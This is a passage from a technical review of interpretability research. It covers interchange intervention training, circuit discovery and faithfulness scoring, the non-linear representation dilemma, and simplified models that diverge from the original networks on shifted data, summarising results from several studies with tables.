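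In the second test, a network read a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and produced the moves through a grid. The program identified the target's size, colour and shape and its horizontal and vertical distance. On commands that combined a size and a shape never seen together in training, exact-match accuracy was 41.7% with ordinary training, 65.7% with interchange training, and 74.8% with interchange training plus a probe loss. But when the target lay to the south-west, a direction missing from training, the same three methods scored 0%, 0.3% and 14.7%. The results also depended substantially on which neurons were assigned to which value.

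In a third test, Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Exchanging phrases between training sentences, a less demanding method than interchange training, was enough for perfect answers. But interchange accuracy stayed very low, because this method did not put the relation between the phrases where the program specified. With interchange training on the middle and upper layers, answer accuracy and interchange accuracy both came close to 100%.

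### Teaching a language model its letters

Most tokens span several letters, so a language model's input does not show how they are spelled. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, used interchange intervention training to supply this information. Their causal model represents each character of a string separately. They assigned each character of a token to its own slice of 16 numbers in an encoder layer of T5-small (60 million parameters).

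In the string-reversal task, suppose the base is "abc" and the source is "def". If the source's "d" replaces the base's "c", the program outputs "dba", and training pushes the network to do the same. The ordinary loss and the interchange loss had equal weight. As with the digits, swaps could cross positions, so the network had to represent "d" the same way wherever it occurred.

The separate tests used tokens that had appeared in training (in-vocabulary) and tokens that had not (out-of-vocabulary).

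| Task | In-vocabulary, ordinary | In-vocabulary, interchange | Out-of-vocabulary, ordinary | Out-of-vocabulary, interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a string | 49.3% | 59.7% | 0.3% | 28.0% |
| Converting units | 86.8% | 95.0% | 65.0% | 67.7% |
| Unscrambling a word | 97.8% | 99.0% | 2.9% | 72.6% |
| Correcting a misspelt word | 69.3% | 77.0% | 63.2% | 63.9% |

On a puzzle that hides reversed words in a row of letters, accuracy on unseen tokens also rose, from 24.1% to 61.3%.

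These out-of-vocabulary results depend on an extra step at test time. Interchange training alone cannot teach a network to spell a token it has never seen, so Huang and colleagues replaced each unseen token with familiar ones and overwrote their slices with the average training activations for the right letters. The layers above the slices often handled these unseen strings correctly, which is good evidence that they read letters from the assigned place. However, the layers below the slices did not generalise to new tokens, and the experimenters supplied the letter activations by hand.

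ByT5, a model that takes in single characters, did much better than interchange training at reversing out-of-vocabulary strings, getting 99.1% right. On tasks that combined spelling with context, such as using the rest of a sentence to decide whether "actuall" should be "actual" or "actually", interchange training scored 46.6%, slightly above the best fine-tuned character-based alternative at 45.3%. Ordinary training scored 36.6%. GPT-3, a far larger model that received only examples in its prompt, scored 78.4%.

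### Predicting blood glucose

In the digit and letter experiments, the program is known to be correct, but *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) tried the method on a problem where the program is only a scientific model. The task was to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes after breakfast. The causal model was a simulator of how the body handles glucose and insulin, with 13 variables such as the glucose in the stomach and the insulin in the liver. The network had one module for each variable, and the modules were connected in the same pattern as the variables.

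The simulator contains feedback loops, which this kind of causal model cannot have, so they removed some terms from its equations. They gave the interchange loss a weight of 0.75 and the ordinary loss 0.25. They trained and validated on 200 virtual patients, 183 of them adults, and tested on 30 others: 10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults. The test set therefore has a mild distribution shift by age.

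| Minutes after the meal | Mean squared error, ordinary | Mean squared error, interchange |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 301 | 256 |
| 45 | 560 | 539 |
| 60 | 981 | 885 |
| 120 | 705 | 643 |

The square roots of these averages give a typical error of about 16 to 31 mg/dL. Interchange training lowered it by roughly 0.5 to 1.6 mg/dL. Esponera and Cinà report reductions of about 16 and 23 mg/dL at the two shortest intervals, but those figures match the remaining errors. At 30 minutes, the spread between training runs was larger than the gain, and they judged the sample too small for a significance test.

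With the original simulator, which includes feedback loops, none of the four architectures improved on every metric at every interval. One architecture had no connections between its modules, so it could not reproduce the causal structure, but its mean squared error was still lower with interchange training at all four intervals. If this result holds up, part of the benefit comes from something other than the causal structure, perhaps from a second loss that stabilizes training on a small dataset.

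The interchange loss fell during training, so the network learned to imitate the simulator's response to swaps. Whether that helps a patient depends on how accurate the simulator is. Esponera and Cinà warn that interchange training will teach the network any mistake in the causal model. All their patients were virtual, so they could not test how well the method works when the simulator differs from a real body.

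### What the unassigned parts can do

The interchange loss swaps only the parts of the network that the developer has assigned. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that the rest of the network can still affect the output. In their example, a network should compute 3x + 2 with three nodes, only one of which is assigned a role in the program. The assigned node supplies 3x + 2, the second adds x and the third subtracts x. The two extra nodes cancel in every ordinary run, and also when training swaps the assigned node, because both still hold x from the base input. The interchange loss is therefore zero, even though patching the second node alone changes the output.

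Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss:

L_strict = Σ_(b,s) ℓ( y_b, N(b, unassigned node from s) )

After such a swap, the output should still be the correct answer for the base input. In the example, patching the second node with a source value x_s changes the output to 3x + 2 + x_s − x, which the new term penalises unless x_s equals x. The term thus penalises any information about the input that an unassigned node passes to the output.

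They used this method to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits, which other researchers can use to test circuit-finding methods. For 85 of them, the causal model is a transformer that a tool called Tracr compiled from a short program. Compiled transformers are a poor test of interpretability methods because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers with more attention heads to imitate them. They assigned each head in the compiled transformer to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one. The last model implements a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit.

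Gupta and colleagues also used these measures as a stopping criterion. They stopped training the 16 main models when two scores on validation data had both reached 100%: agreement with the program when assigned parts were swapped, and unchanged answers when unassigned parts were swapped. They also trained a second set of models without the strictness loss and patched every node in both sets. In the second set, some nodes outside the circuit had large effects on the output. Such effects were much smaller in the models trained with the strictness loss.

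Optimising an interpretability measure achieved what InterpBench's developers wanted, largely because their goal was narrow. The models needed a known circuit on one task with randomly sampled inputs, and they did not have to generalise. Gupta and colleagues note that the unassigned parts of the models become constant on the task's inputs but may vary on others, and that even a constant contribution can matter to the output. Scoring a circuit is also difficult even when the right one is known, since some faithfulness scores rank a worse circuit on these models above a better one.

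### Flexible maps and untrained networks

So far, the developer has chosen the assigned neurons before training. A researcher studying a finished network doesn't know where a value like S might be and usually has to search for it. The standard method, distributed alignment search, learns an alignment map φ that transforms a layer's activations into new coordinates. The method swaps a few of those coordinates between two runs, then transforms the result back with φ⁻¹. The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts φ until the network's outputs after the swaps match the program's outputs after the corresponding swaps.

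In most work, φ is linear, essentially a rotation. This reflects the hypothesis that networks store concepts along directions in activation space. The definition of causal abstraction, however, permits any invertible map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on φ the test becomes empty, because any algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof needs five assumptions:

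- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector can produce each possible output.
- The network is large enough for its neurons to match the order of steps in the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how an unlimited map can implement the algorithm itself, whatever the network does. Since each input produces unique activations in a layer, φ can in effect recognise the input, run the algorithm and write the value of S into the coordinates that the researcher will swap. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can look up an activation vector that makes the network give the required answer.

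Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find such maps. They used Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. Their program for the John and Mary task first works out the order of the names ("A and B … A gave to" or "A and B … B gave to") and then picks the answer. With an invertible neural network as φ, interchange accuracy reached 100% on Pythia models with random weights. These scores come from held-out sentences, so φ had not merely memorised its training pairs. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000.

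The experiments support a narrower claim than the theorem. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, a flexible map found two plausible algorithms in every layer, but accuracy stayed at about 50% for a third, which copies the first input. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map lacked the capacity to find it.

They also note that the theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. That map is an extreme case of overfitting, since it requires complete information about the network and its activations. The theorem doesn't imply that a researcher could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Defenders of causal abstraction could therefore reply that a map should count as evidence only if it holds on inputs unlike those used to fit it. The random Pythia models weaken this reply, since their maps carried over to held-out sentences, though these were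 of the same kind.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. On the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps scored close to perfect only at the end of training, and their score rose roughly in step with the model's own accuracy, as a useful measure's should. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) offer similar evidence in their paper on *pyvene*, a software library for interventions. They looked for the gender of a name in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. A linear probe reached 100% accuracy in almost every place they tested, while swaps along a single learned direction worked in far fewer. Sutter and colleagues accept that the linear restriction avoids the problem, but the dilemma in their title is that it would also miss concepts stored non-linearly, and they cite growing evidence that networks store some concepts this way.

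Probes have the same trade-off, because a powerful enough classifier can learn a concept by itself. Researchers responded with controls, such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but Sutter and colleagues regard the debate as unresolved. A natural control for alignment maps is to fit the same map to an untrained copy of the network. If the untrained copy matches the trained network's score, the score is little evidence of what training has produced.

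The theorem doesn't apply to interchange intervention training with a fixed block, because the developer has no map to adjust. If the swaps match the program, the match comes from the network's own weights, and the remaining doubt is whether it holds for inputs and swaps outside training. Trying many assignments and keeping the one with the best score brings back some flexibility. Training a flexible φ together with the network would bring back far more. The interchange term could then fall almost to zero through changes to φ alone, and training would put little pressure on the network to implement the program.

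## Circuit faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

Like an alignment map, a circuit is a description that researchers fit to a trained network. Circuit discovery keeps the model's weights fixed, so the model cannot change to suit the measure. If the resulting circuit is poor, either the search missed a better one or the faithfulness score ranked the better one lower.

Most researchers have tried to improve the search for circuits, but *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the faithfulness score. It compares pairs of circuits of the same size. In many pairs, the circuit with the higher score did not reproduce the model's answers better on new prompts.

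### Four ways to search for a circuit

GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, too many for anyone to test every possible circuit. Geng and colleagues used four search methods, which differ in how they decide which edges to keep.

ACDC starts with the whole model and works backwards from the output. It replaces the activation on one edge with its value from a corrupted prompt, deletes the edge if the output barely changes, and moves on to the next edge. This is slow because each edge needs its own run.

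Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of all these replacements at once. Take an edge from component u to component v, and let z be u's output on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. The estimated change in the loss L is

score(u → v) = (z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the loss with respect to v's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. However, if the loss happens to be flat around the clean prompt, the edge scores zero, even if the full replacement would change the output a great deal. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. They called the new method EAP-IG, for integrated gradients.

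The fourth method, Edge-SP, gives every edge a mask value. Gradient descent adjusts these values to remove as many edges as possible while keeping the output close to the full model's.

Researchers used to judge circuit-finding methods by how many components their circuits shared with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues found that the circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both overlapped heavily with the known ones, but that EAP-IG's were more faithful, so they concluded that measuring overlap cannot replace measuring faithfulness. This is sensible, since a circuit that behaves differently from the model can mislead anyone who studies it. But when researchers rely on faithfulness scores, an error in the score can change which circuit they accept.

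### How the test changes the score

A good search method can appear to fail when it is tested against the wrong circuit. Earlier work reported that three search methods failed to recover the correct circuits in the compiled transformers that Miller and colleagues studied. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but the supposedly correct circuits included edges that are needed only under zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and compared the results with the circuits needed under resampling. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

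A trained model has no such answer key, and researchers measure faithfulness in different ways. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. For the John and Mary circuit, the score rose when they ablated single edges instead of whole components, and fell when they ignored the token positions that the circuit specifies. With mean ablation, the score rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Averaging the logit differences before dividing also gave a lower score than averaging the ratios for individual prompts.

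They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests whether the circuit itself produces the signal that a name should come next. Mean ablation supplies that signal, so it tests only whether the circuit picks the right name.

### The prompts on which a circuit does worst

Even with a fixed method, an average score can hide prompts on which the circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts for three published circuits: the John and Mary circuit, the Greater-Than circuit and the docstring circuit. The Greater-Than circuit completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. The docstring circuit predicts which parameter a Python function's written description should mention next.

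For each circuit, they sampled a million pairs of prompts, each made up of a clean prompt and a donor that supplies the replacement activations. For each pair, they computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's. For scale, if the model were certain of one word and the circuit gave it a probability of 1%, the divergence would be 4.6. In the results below, the donors differ from the clean prompts only in the details the task depends on.

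| Circuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The bad prompts for the John and Mary circuit look ordinary. In one, Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob gives a necklace to someone. The model's top answer is "Stephen", but the circuit's is "Jacob". When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso allowed any donor, including one with a different place and object, the average divergence rose to 5.15, and six of the ten worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. They suspect that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts, but they did not look for them. The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even on its ten worst pairs, its top answer was always a valid year.

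They also worked out how many prompts such a test needs. If we draw n independent prompts, the number whose divergence falls below the true p-th percentile follows a binomial distribution. Suppose we use a slightly higher percentile of the sample, p + ε, as a cautious estimate. The probability that it is at least as high as the true value is

F(⌈(p + ε)n⌉ − 1; n, p)

where F is the cumulative binomial distribution. To be 95% sure of an upper bound on the 99th percentile with ε = 0.005, a researcher needs 1,049 prompts. Circuit searches often use far fewer; Geng and colleagues gave each of theirs 100.

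*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* suggests that search methods could minimise the worst-case divergence instead of the average, but does not test this. The worst case over a large sample depends heavily on a few prompts, so it might be a noisy objective.

### Pairs of circuits with the same number of edges

These studies show that a circuit's score can change a lot, but not whether the ranking of circuits changes too. A search depends only on the ranking, so if changing the ablation lowered every circuit's score by the same amount, the search would still select the same circuit.

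Geng and colleagues therefore compared circuits in pairs. Both circuits in a pair have the same size, since a larger circuit would naturally tend to preserve more of the model's behaviour. Each circuit S gets two numbers:

F(S) = −(average KL divergence between model and circuit, on 100 validation prompts)

Q(S) = share of answers on which circuit and model agree, on 100 other prompts

Higher is better for both. Geng and colleagues computed F under resampling, mean ablation and zero ablation, but they always measured Q under resampling, with three donors for each prompt. For Greater-Than, Q instead counts how often the circuit gives a permissible year. They call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other the worse one, W. The score misranks the pair when

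Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

F and Q measure different things, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Suppose the model gives "John" a probability of 0.51 and "Mary" 0.49. One circuit gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and another gives them 0.90 and 0.10. The first circuit's KL divergence is about 0.001 and the second's about 0.49, so the first has a much higher F. But its top answer is "Mary", so only the second circuit agrees with the model. One could still reasonably say that the first circuit describes the model better on this prompt. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two rankings need not match. They ask how often the rankings conflict in practice and how many correct answers a researcher loses by using F to choose a circuit.

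### Misranking without a search

In their first experiment, Geng and colleagues removed components at random from a known circuit and added the same number from outside it. They made 30 versions at each level of replacement, from one component to 75% of the circuit. They used no search and kept every version, whatever its score, so any misranking has to come from the evaluation.

Four of the tasks, the three above and one that predicts the letters of an acronym, use circuits that people found in trained language models. The percentages below are the share of misranked pairs among the edited circuits. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from following the score in those pairs.

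| Task | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Under zero ablation, the Greater-Than score was no better than chance at identifying the better circuit. The published circuit gave a permissible year 99.7% of the time. When Geng and colleagues replaced half of its edges, the average fell to 55.7%, yet the score misranked 26 of the 30 comparisons between the published circuit and these damaged versions. The published circuit is also the one that did best on its worst prompts under resampling.

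The other ten tasks come from InterpBench, whose small transformers were trained to contain known circuits. On one task, zero ablation misranked 72% of the comparisons with the known circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. Resampling misranked about 1%, with an average loss of less than a tenth of a point. Across all ten tasks, resampling never wrongly ranked a circuit above or below the known one with a loss of five points or more.

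Because Q always uses resampling, a conflict between Q and a zero-ablation score is partly a conflict between two ablation methods. A defender of zero ablation could borrow Miller and colleagues' argument that the two methods set the circuit different tasks. The InterpBench results weaken this defence, since a useful score should not rank a known circuit below a badly damaged version of it. But even in InterpBench, components outside the circuit can supply a constant that later components need, and zero ablation removes it.

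### Misranking among the circuits that searches find

Random edits produce many circuits that nobody would consider using, so Geng and colleagues ran each of the four search methods 30 times per task, forced every resulting circuit to the size of the known one, and compared circuits found by the same method. For the four tasks in trained language models, the shares of misranked pairs and the average losses were as follows.

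| Search method | F under resampling | F under mean ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Under resampling, the score misranked 13.2% to 24.4% of these pairs, compared with 4.4% to 7.8% of the randomly edited ones. The higher rates could arise even if the searches did not exploit the score. Random editing yields some nearly intact circuits and some nearly useless ones, which even a rough score can rank correctly. A competent search returns circuits of similar quality, so small errors in the score change more of the rankings, which is a regressional Goodhart failure.

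On the John and Mary task under resampling, the score misranked 8 of 180 comparisons between the published circuit and a random edit, but 23 of 30 between the published circuit and one from EAP-IG. A search that finds high-scoring circuits may also find circuits that score higher than their quality warrants. But near-ties could also explain the result, because EAP-IG's circuits were the closest to the published circuit in quality, and the other three methods had no misranked comparisons with it on this task.

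The losses under resampling were usually small, with a median of 0.67 points among the 959 misranked pairs. Only 36 pairs lost five points or more. Q is computed from 100 prompts with three donors each, so for tasks with one answer per prompt, a loss of 0.67 points is two answers out of 300. The order within some of these pairs would probably reverse on another hundred prompts. The percentages also count ties as not misranked, so the score did not necessarily rank all the other pairs correctly.

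Changing the scoring formula did not help much. On the same pairs under resampling, the overall misranking rate was 18.0% for KL divergence, 16.4% for logit difference and 17.6% for a similar score based on probabilities. Across the three ablations, all three scores favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons. Agreement between scores is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because they all come from the same ablated runs.

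### How ablation disturbs the circuit it tests

Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. When a researcher replaces the signals from outside a circuit, the components inside it process inputs they would not receive in the full model.

In an invented example, component H passes on its signal only when its total input exceeds 2.5. In the full model, H receives 2 from a component in the circuit and 1 from a component outside it, so it is active. Zero ablation removes the 1, leaving H with only 2, so it becomes inactive. A circuit that contains H then scores no higher than one without it. Another circuit that instead uses a weaker component that doesn't need the outside input could score higher, even though the full model relies on H. Mean ablation would keep the 1, and so would resampling if the outside input is the same for every prompt. If that input varies, resampling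 may replace it with the wrong value from another prompt.

Geng and colleagues tested this explanation on 100 misranked pairs of circuits from the search results. They left both circuits in each pair unchanged, but supplied some of the excluded connections with the activations that the full model computes for the same prompt. They grouped the connections by the component that receives them and tried ten random selections of groups at each of five sizes, from 80% of the groups down to 5%. A selection counted as a repair if it made the score favour the better circuit on both the validation prompts and the test prompts.

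They found a repair for 96 of the 100 pairs: 49 of the 50 misranked under resampling, 23 of the 25 under mean ablation and 24 of the 25 under zero ablation. A selection at the 5% level was enough for 60 pairs, and the median selection at that level restored 17 connections into a single component.

The repairs also worked on new prompts, so they are not just accidents of the validation set. They show that the ranking depends on signals from outside the circuits, sometimes on very few of them. It is less clear whether restoring those signals corrects the score.

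- Geng and colleagues chose the 100 pairs. Each had a loss of at least half a point and was misranked on both sets of prompts, so the 96% does not apply to misranked pairs in general.
- Each pair had up to 50 attempts, and any reversal larger than a tiny numerical tolerance counted.
- There was no control group. If the same procedure reversed correctly ranked pairs just as often, it would show that the rankings are fragile, not that intact signals improve them.
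- The restored signals come from the prompt being tested, so they may carry information that the circuit could not compute itself.

For pairs misranked under resampling, context distortion affects the standard, Q, as well as the score, F, because both come from circuits running with replaced signals. Geng and colleagues did not recompute Q after restoring the signals, so the circuit they call better might not be better in the restored context.

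A high Q also does not show that a circuit contains the right mechanism, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge. On one InterpBench task, circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced still gave the same answer as the model 90% of the time. On the docstring task, the published circuit did so only 34% of the time. The study provides convincing evidence that faithfulness scores and held-out behaviour can rank circuits differently, and that zero ablation can make the conflict severe. Its evidence about which circuit is the true one is weaker. Geng and colleagues describe restoration as a diagnostic and leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

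### What this implies for a loss

Geng and colleagues did not train any model on a faithfulness score, so the consequences for training are inferred. The most direct consequence concerns how circuits are selected. When Khadka keeps the most faithful circuit from several runs of his agent, he may keep the wrong one if the circuits are of similar quality, though under resampling it would usually be only slightly worse than the best.

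A loss term that rewards a circuit's faithfulness would make the same ranking errors, and gradient descent would act on them at every step. In the invented example, training could lower H's threshold from 2.5 to 1.5. H would then stay active under zero ablation and the circuit's score would rise, although the full model would still use the same components to produce its answer. The loss would have rewarded better performance in a state that occurs only during the test. A loss that averages over prompts could also fall while the circuit gets worse on a few of them, such as those with a necklace.

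Training might also turn out better than this comparison suggests. The misranking study tested circuits under ablation in a model that had not been trained for it. If the weights can change, training could move the whole computation into the circuit, so that signals from outside it no longer matter and the score becomes accurate. The strictness loss used to build InterpBench did something similar for small models on narrow tasks. A developer could check whether training had moved the computation by testing the trained model with a type of ablation that the loss did not use, and the intact model on new prompts.

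## Simplified models and circuits that match only on familiar data

A simplified description of a model is most useful if it predicts the model's behavior on untested inputs. Faithfulness scores can misrank circuits even on prompts like those used to find them. New kinds of input add a further risk, because a description that matches the model on familiar data can omit what the model needs to handle other data.

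In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) made simplified copies of small transformers and compared each copy with its original on both familiar and shifted data.

### Three ways to simplify an attention head

An attention head computes a query vector at the current position in the text and a key vector at each position it can read from. The dot product of the query with each key gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. To learn what a head responds to, researchers often look only at the few directions in which its keys and queries are largest. Friedman and colleagues tested this practice by running the model with everything else removed. They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and simplified the head in three ways.

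- Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the k perpendicular directions that preserve as much of the vectors' total squared length as possible. The copy projects every key and query onto these directions before it computes attention.
- Clustering sorts the keys into groups and, separately, the queries. The copy replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position. Unlike the other two, it does not depend on any data.

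The rest of the model stays the same, so any change in the output comes from the simplification.

### Deeper brackets and unseen programming languages

The first test used sequences of balanced brackets, such as "([]{})". Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep, and scored them on predicting closing brackets at least 10 positions after the matching opening brackets. To predict the right type, a model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models seemed to do this by computing the nesting depth in the first layer and using it in the second to locate the bracket.

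The familiar test data had the same patterns of opening and closing brackets as the training data, but with different bracket types. The original models were always right on this data, almost always right on new patterns, and right about 75% of the time on sequences nested more deeply than in training.

A simplified copy of the model that kept only four dimensions of the second layer's keys and queries gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar data. On new patterns, the copy deviated considerably, although the original still answered almost perfectly. Copies simplified by clustering had the same weakness. A copy with eight dimensions also failed on some deeper sequences, at depths 11 and 12, that the original got right.

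One-hot attention, by contrast, matched the original model everywhere except on deeper sequences, where it was slightly more accurate. The original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly because it also attended to other brackets. One-hot attention removes that interference.

For the second test, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions. They then simplified one head at a time with SVD and measured how often the prediction stayed the same. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the models had not seen in training. Agreement was no lower on Java with deeper nesting, possibly because other clues in human-written code reveal which bracket comes next.

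The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. One attention head seemed to be an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. When this head was reduced to 16 of its 64 dimensions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original model for repeated names 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on an unseen language.

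These copies therefore tended to underestimate how well the original generalises. But in the code test, Friedman and colleagues counted only characters that the original had predicted correctly, so every disagreement was an error by the copy. The same was nearly true of the new bracket patterns, where the original made almost no mistakes. The copy could have outperformed the original only on the deeper brackets, and there it did better or worse depending on how it was simplified. The models were small, and each copy simplified one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might widen the gaps.

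### Why a few directions stop being enough

An invented example shows one reason a simplified model can match only on familiar data. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. On familiar data their average squares are 9 and 1, so a one-dimensional copy keeps the first coordinate and loses 10% of the total. On new data the average squares are 4 and 5, and the same copy loses 5 of the 9 units, or 56%. Even the best one-dimensional copy for the new data would lose 4 units.

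Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, prove a general result about the avoidable part, which is 1 unit here. They study sparse autoencoders and transcoders, tools that rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Let Π be the projection onto the r directions that the explanation keeps and Π_new the projection onto the best r directions for the new data. Then

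avoidable loss ≥ (γ / 2) × ‖Π_new − Π‖²

where γ is the difference between the average squares along the r-th and (r+1)-th largest directions of the new data. In the example, γ is 1 and the squared distance is 2, so the bound gives exactly 1. Whenever γ is above zero, any mismatch between the two sets of directions has a cost.

Lim and colleagues also propose a remedy: rotating the dictionary towards the directions that the new data use, then refitting it. They report that this matched or beat full retraining on the new data in tests of causal faithfulness. Their method requires activations from the new data but no labels.

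The loss in this formula is missing activation, but a small part of an activation can have a large effect on the answer. Friedman and colleagues suggest that a feature may be faint because it is rare in the training data or hard to compute, yet still matter on new data. In their visualisations of the bracket models, the main directions captured coarse facts, such as whether a depth is odd or even, while generalising seemed to require finer distinctions. Fitting the copy on a wider range of data would help if the important directions are large on the added data, but SVD could still drop them if they are small everywhere.

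### What a stopping rule based on the copy would do

Friedman and colleagues did not use their copies to decide when to stop training, but their results suggest that doing so could stop it too early. The bracket models reached perfect accuracy on familiar data early in training and learned new patterns later. If a developer stopped training once a four-dimensional copy agreed with the model on 99% of familiar data, the model might meet that criterion before it generalised. The copy would have little to leave out if the model had not yet learned the finer distinctions.

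The developer could instead continue training until the copy itself handles new patterns. Since the copy does worse than the model, training would continue after the model was good enough, and the copy might never meet the condition. But testing a one-hot copy on deeper brackets could lead the developer to stop too soon.

A copy could also mislead a developer who is choosing between checkpoints. In an invented example, checkpoint A gets 96% of new patterns right and its copy gets 70%, while checkpoint B gets 90% and its copy gets 82%. A rule based on the copy's accuracy would keep B, even though A generalises better. This could happen if A relied more on small directions, because the rule would then penalise the features that make A generalise. Friedman and colleagues compared finished models, so how often such reversals occur is unknown.

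A developer who has labelled examples of the new data can test the model on them directly. With only unlabelled examples, the developer can still check whether the copy and the model agree, since that comparison doesn't require correct answers. Developers are most tempted to rely on the copy when they have neither kind of example, but then they can't check whether it still matches the model.

### How much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it

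Circuits also depend on data, because a search keeps the edges that matter on a particular set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how much the circuits found by EAP-IG, the gradient-based search method, change when the prompts change. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on the John and Mary task, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement.

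They varied the prompts in three ways. The first, bootstrapping, samples from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The second generates new prompts from the same templates, and the third paraphrases the original prompts. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number found in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges with 72 in common have an overlap of 0.56. Circuit error is how often the circuit's answer differs from the model's.

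| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | 0.561 | 44% |
| Fresh prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.799 | 15% |

Resampling the same prompts disturbs the circuits more than replacing the prompts does, which seems odd. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts. The three rows are also not strictly comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for the subject–verb task, on which circuits in one Llama model had errors of about 75%.

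The circuits often performed poorly even on the prompts used to find them. The search started with 30 edges and added more only until some path connected the input to the output. Méloux and colleagues scored each circuit on its discovery prompts, so these errors do not measure performance on new data, but they do show that a single run may return an unrepresentative circuit.

But circuits that differ greatly can also work about equally well. Méloux and colleagues tried seven versions of the search on the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six produced circuits with errors of 19% or 20%, although their overlap with a median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1.

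### Different edges, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such differences in structure mean that the model computes its answer differently. In their main task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should produce the target. They varied only how common the words were in the model's training text, using four frequency bands and a control that mixed them in natural proportions. They ran ACDC, the edge-by-edge search, on three independent samples per condition in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

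In the largest model (1.4 billion parameters), two circuits from the same word-frequency band overlapped by 0.385 on average, and two from different bands overlapped by 0.366. The difference ranged from 0.013 to 0.032 across all five models. It was statistically reliable, but most of the variation between circuits appeared even when word frequency stayed the same.

Makou and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other conditions. Circuits in the largest model averaged 88% accuracy on their own condition and 86% on the others, and the other models had similar differences. For every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' accuracy. The edges found in only one condition had no accuracy when used alone, and only 1–2% of them reappeared in all three samples. Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom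 specialization.

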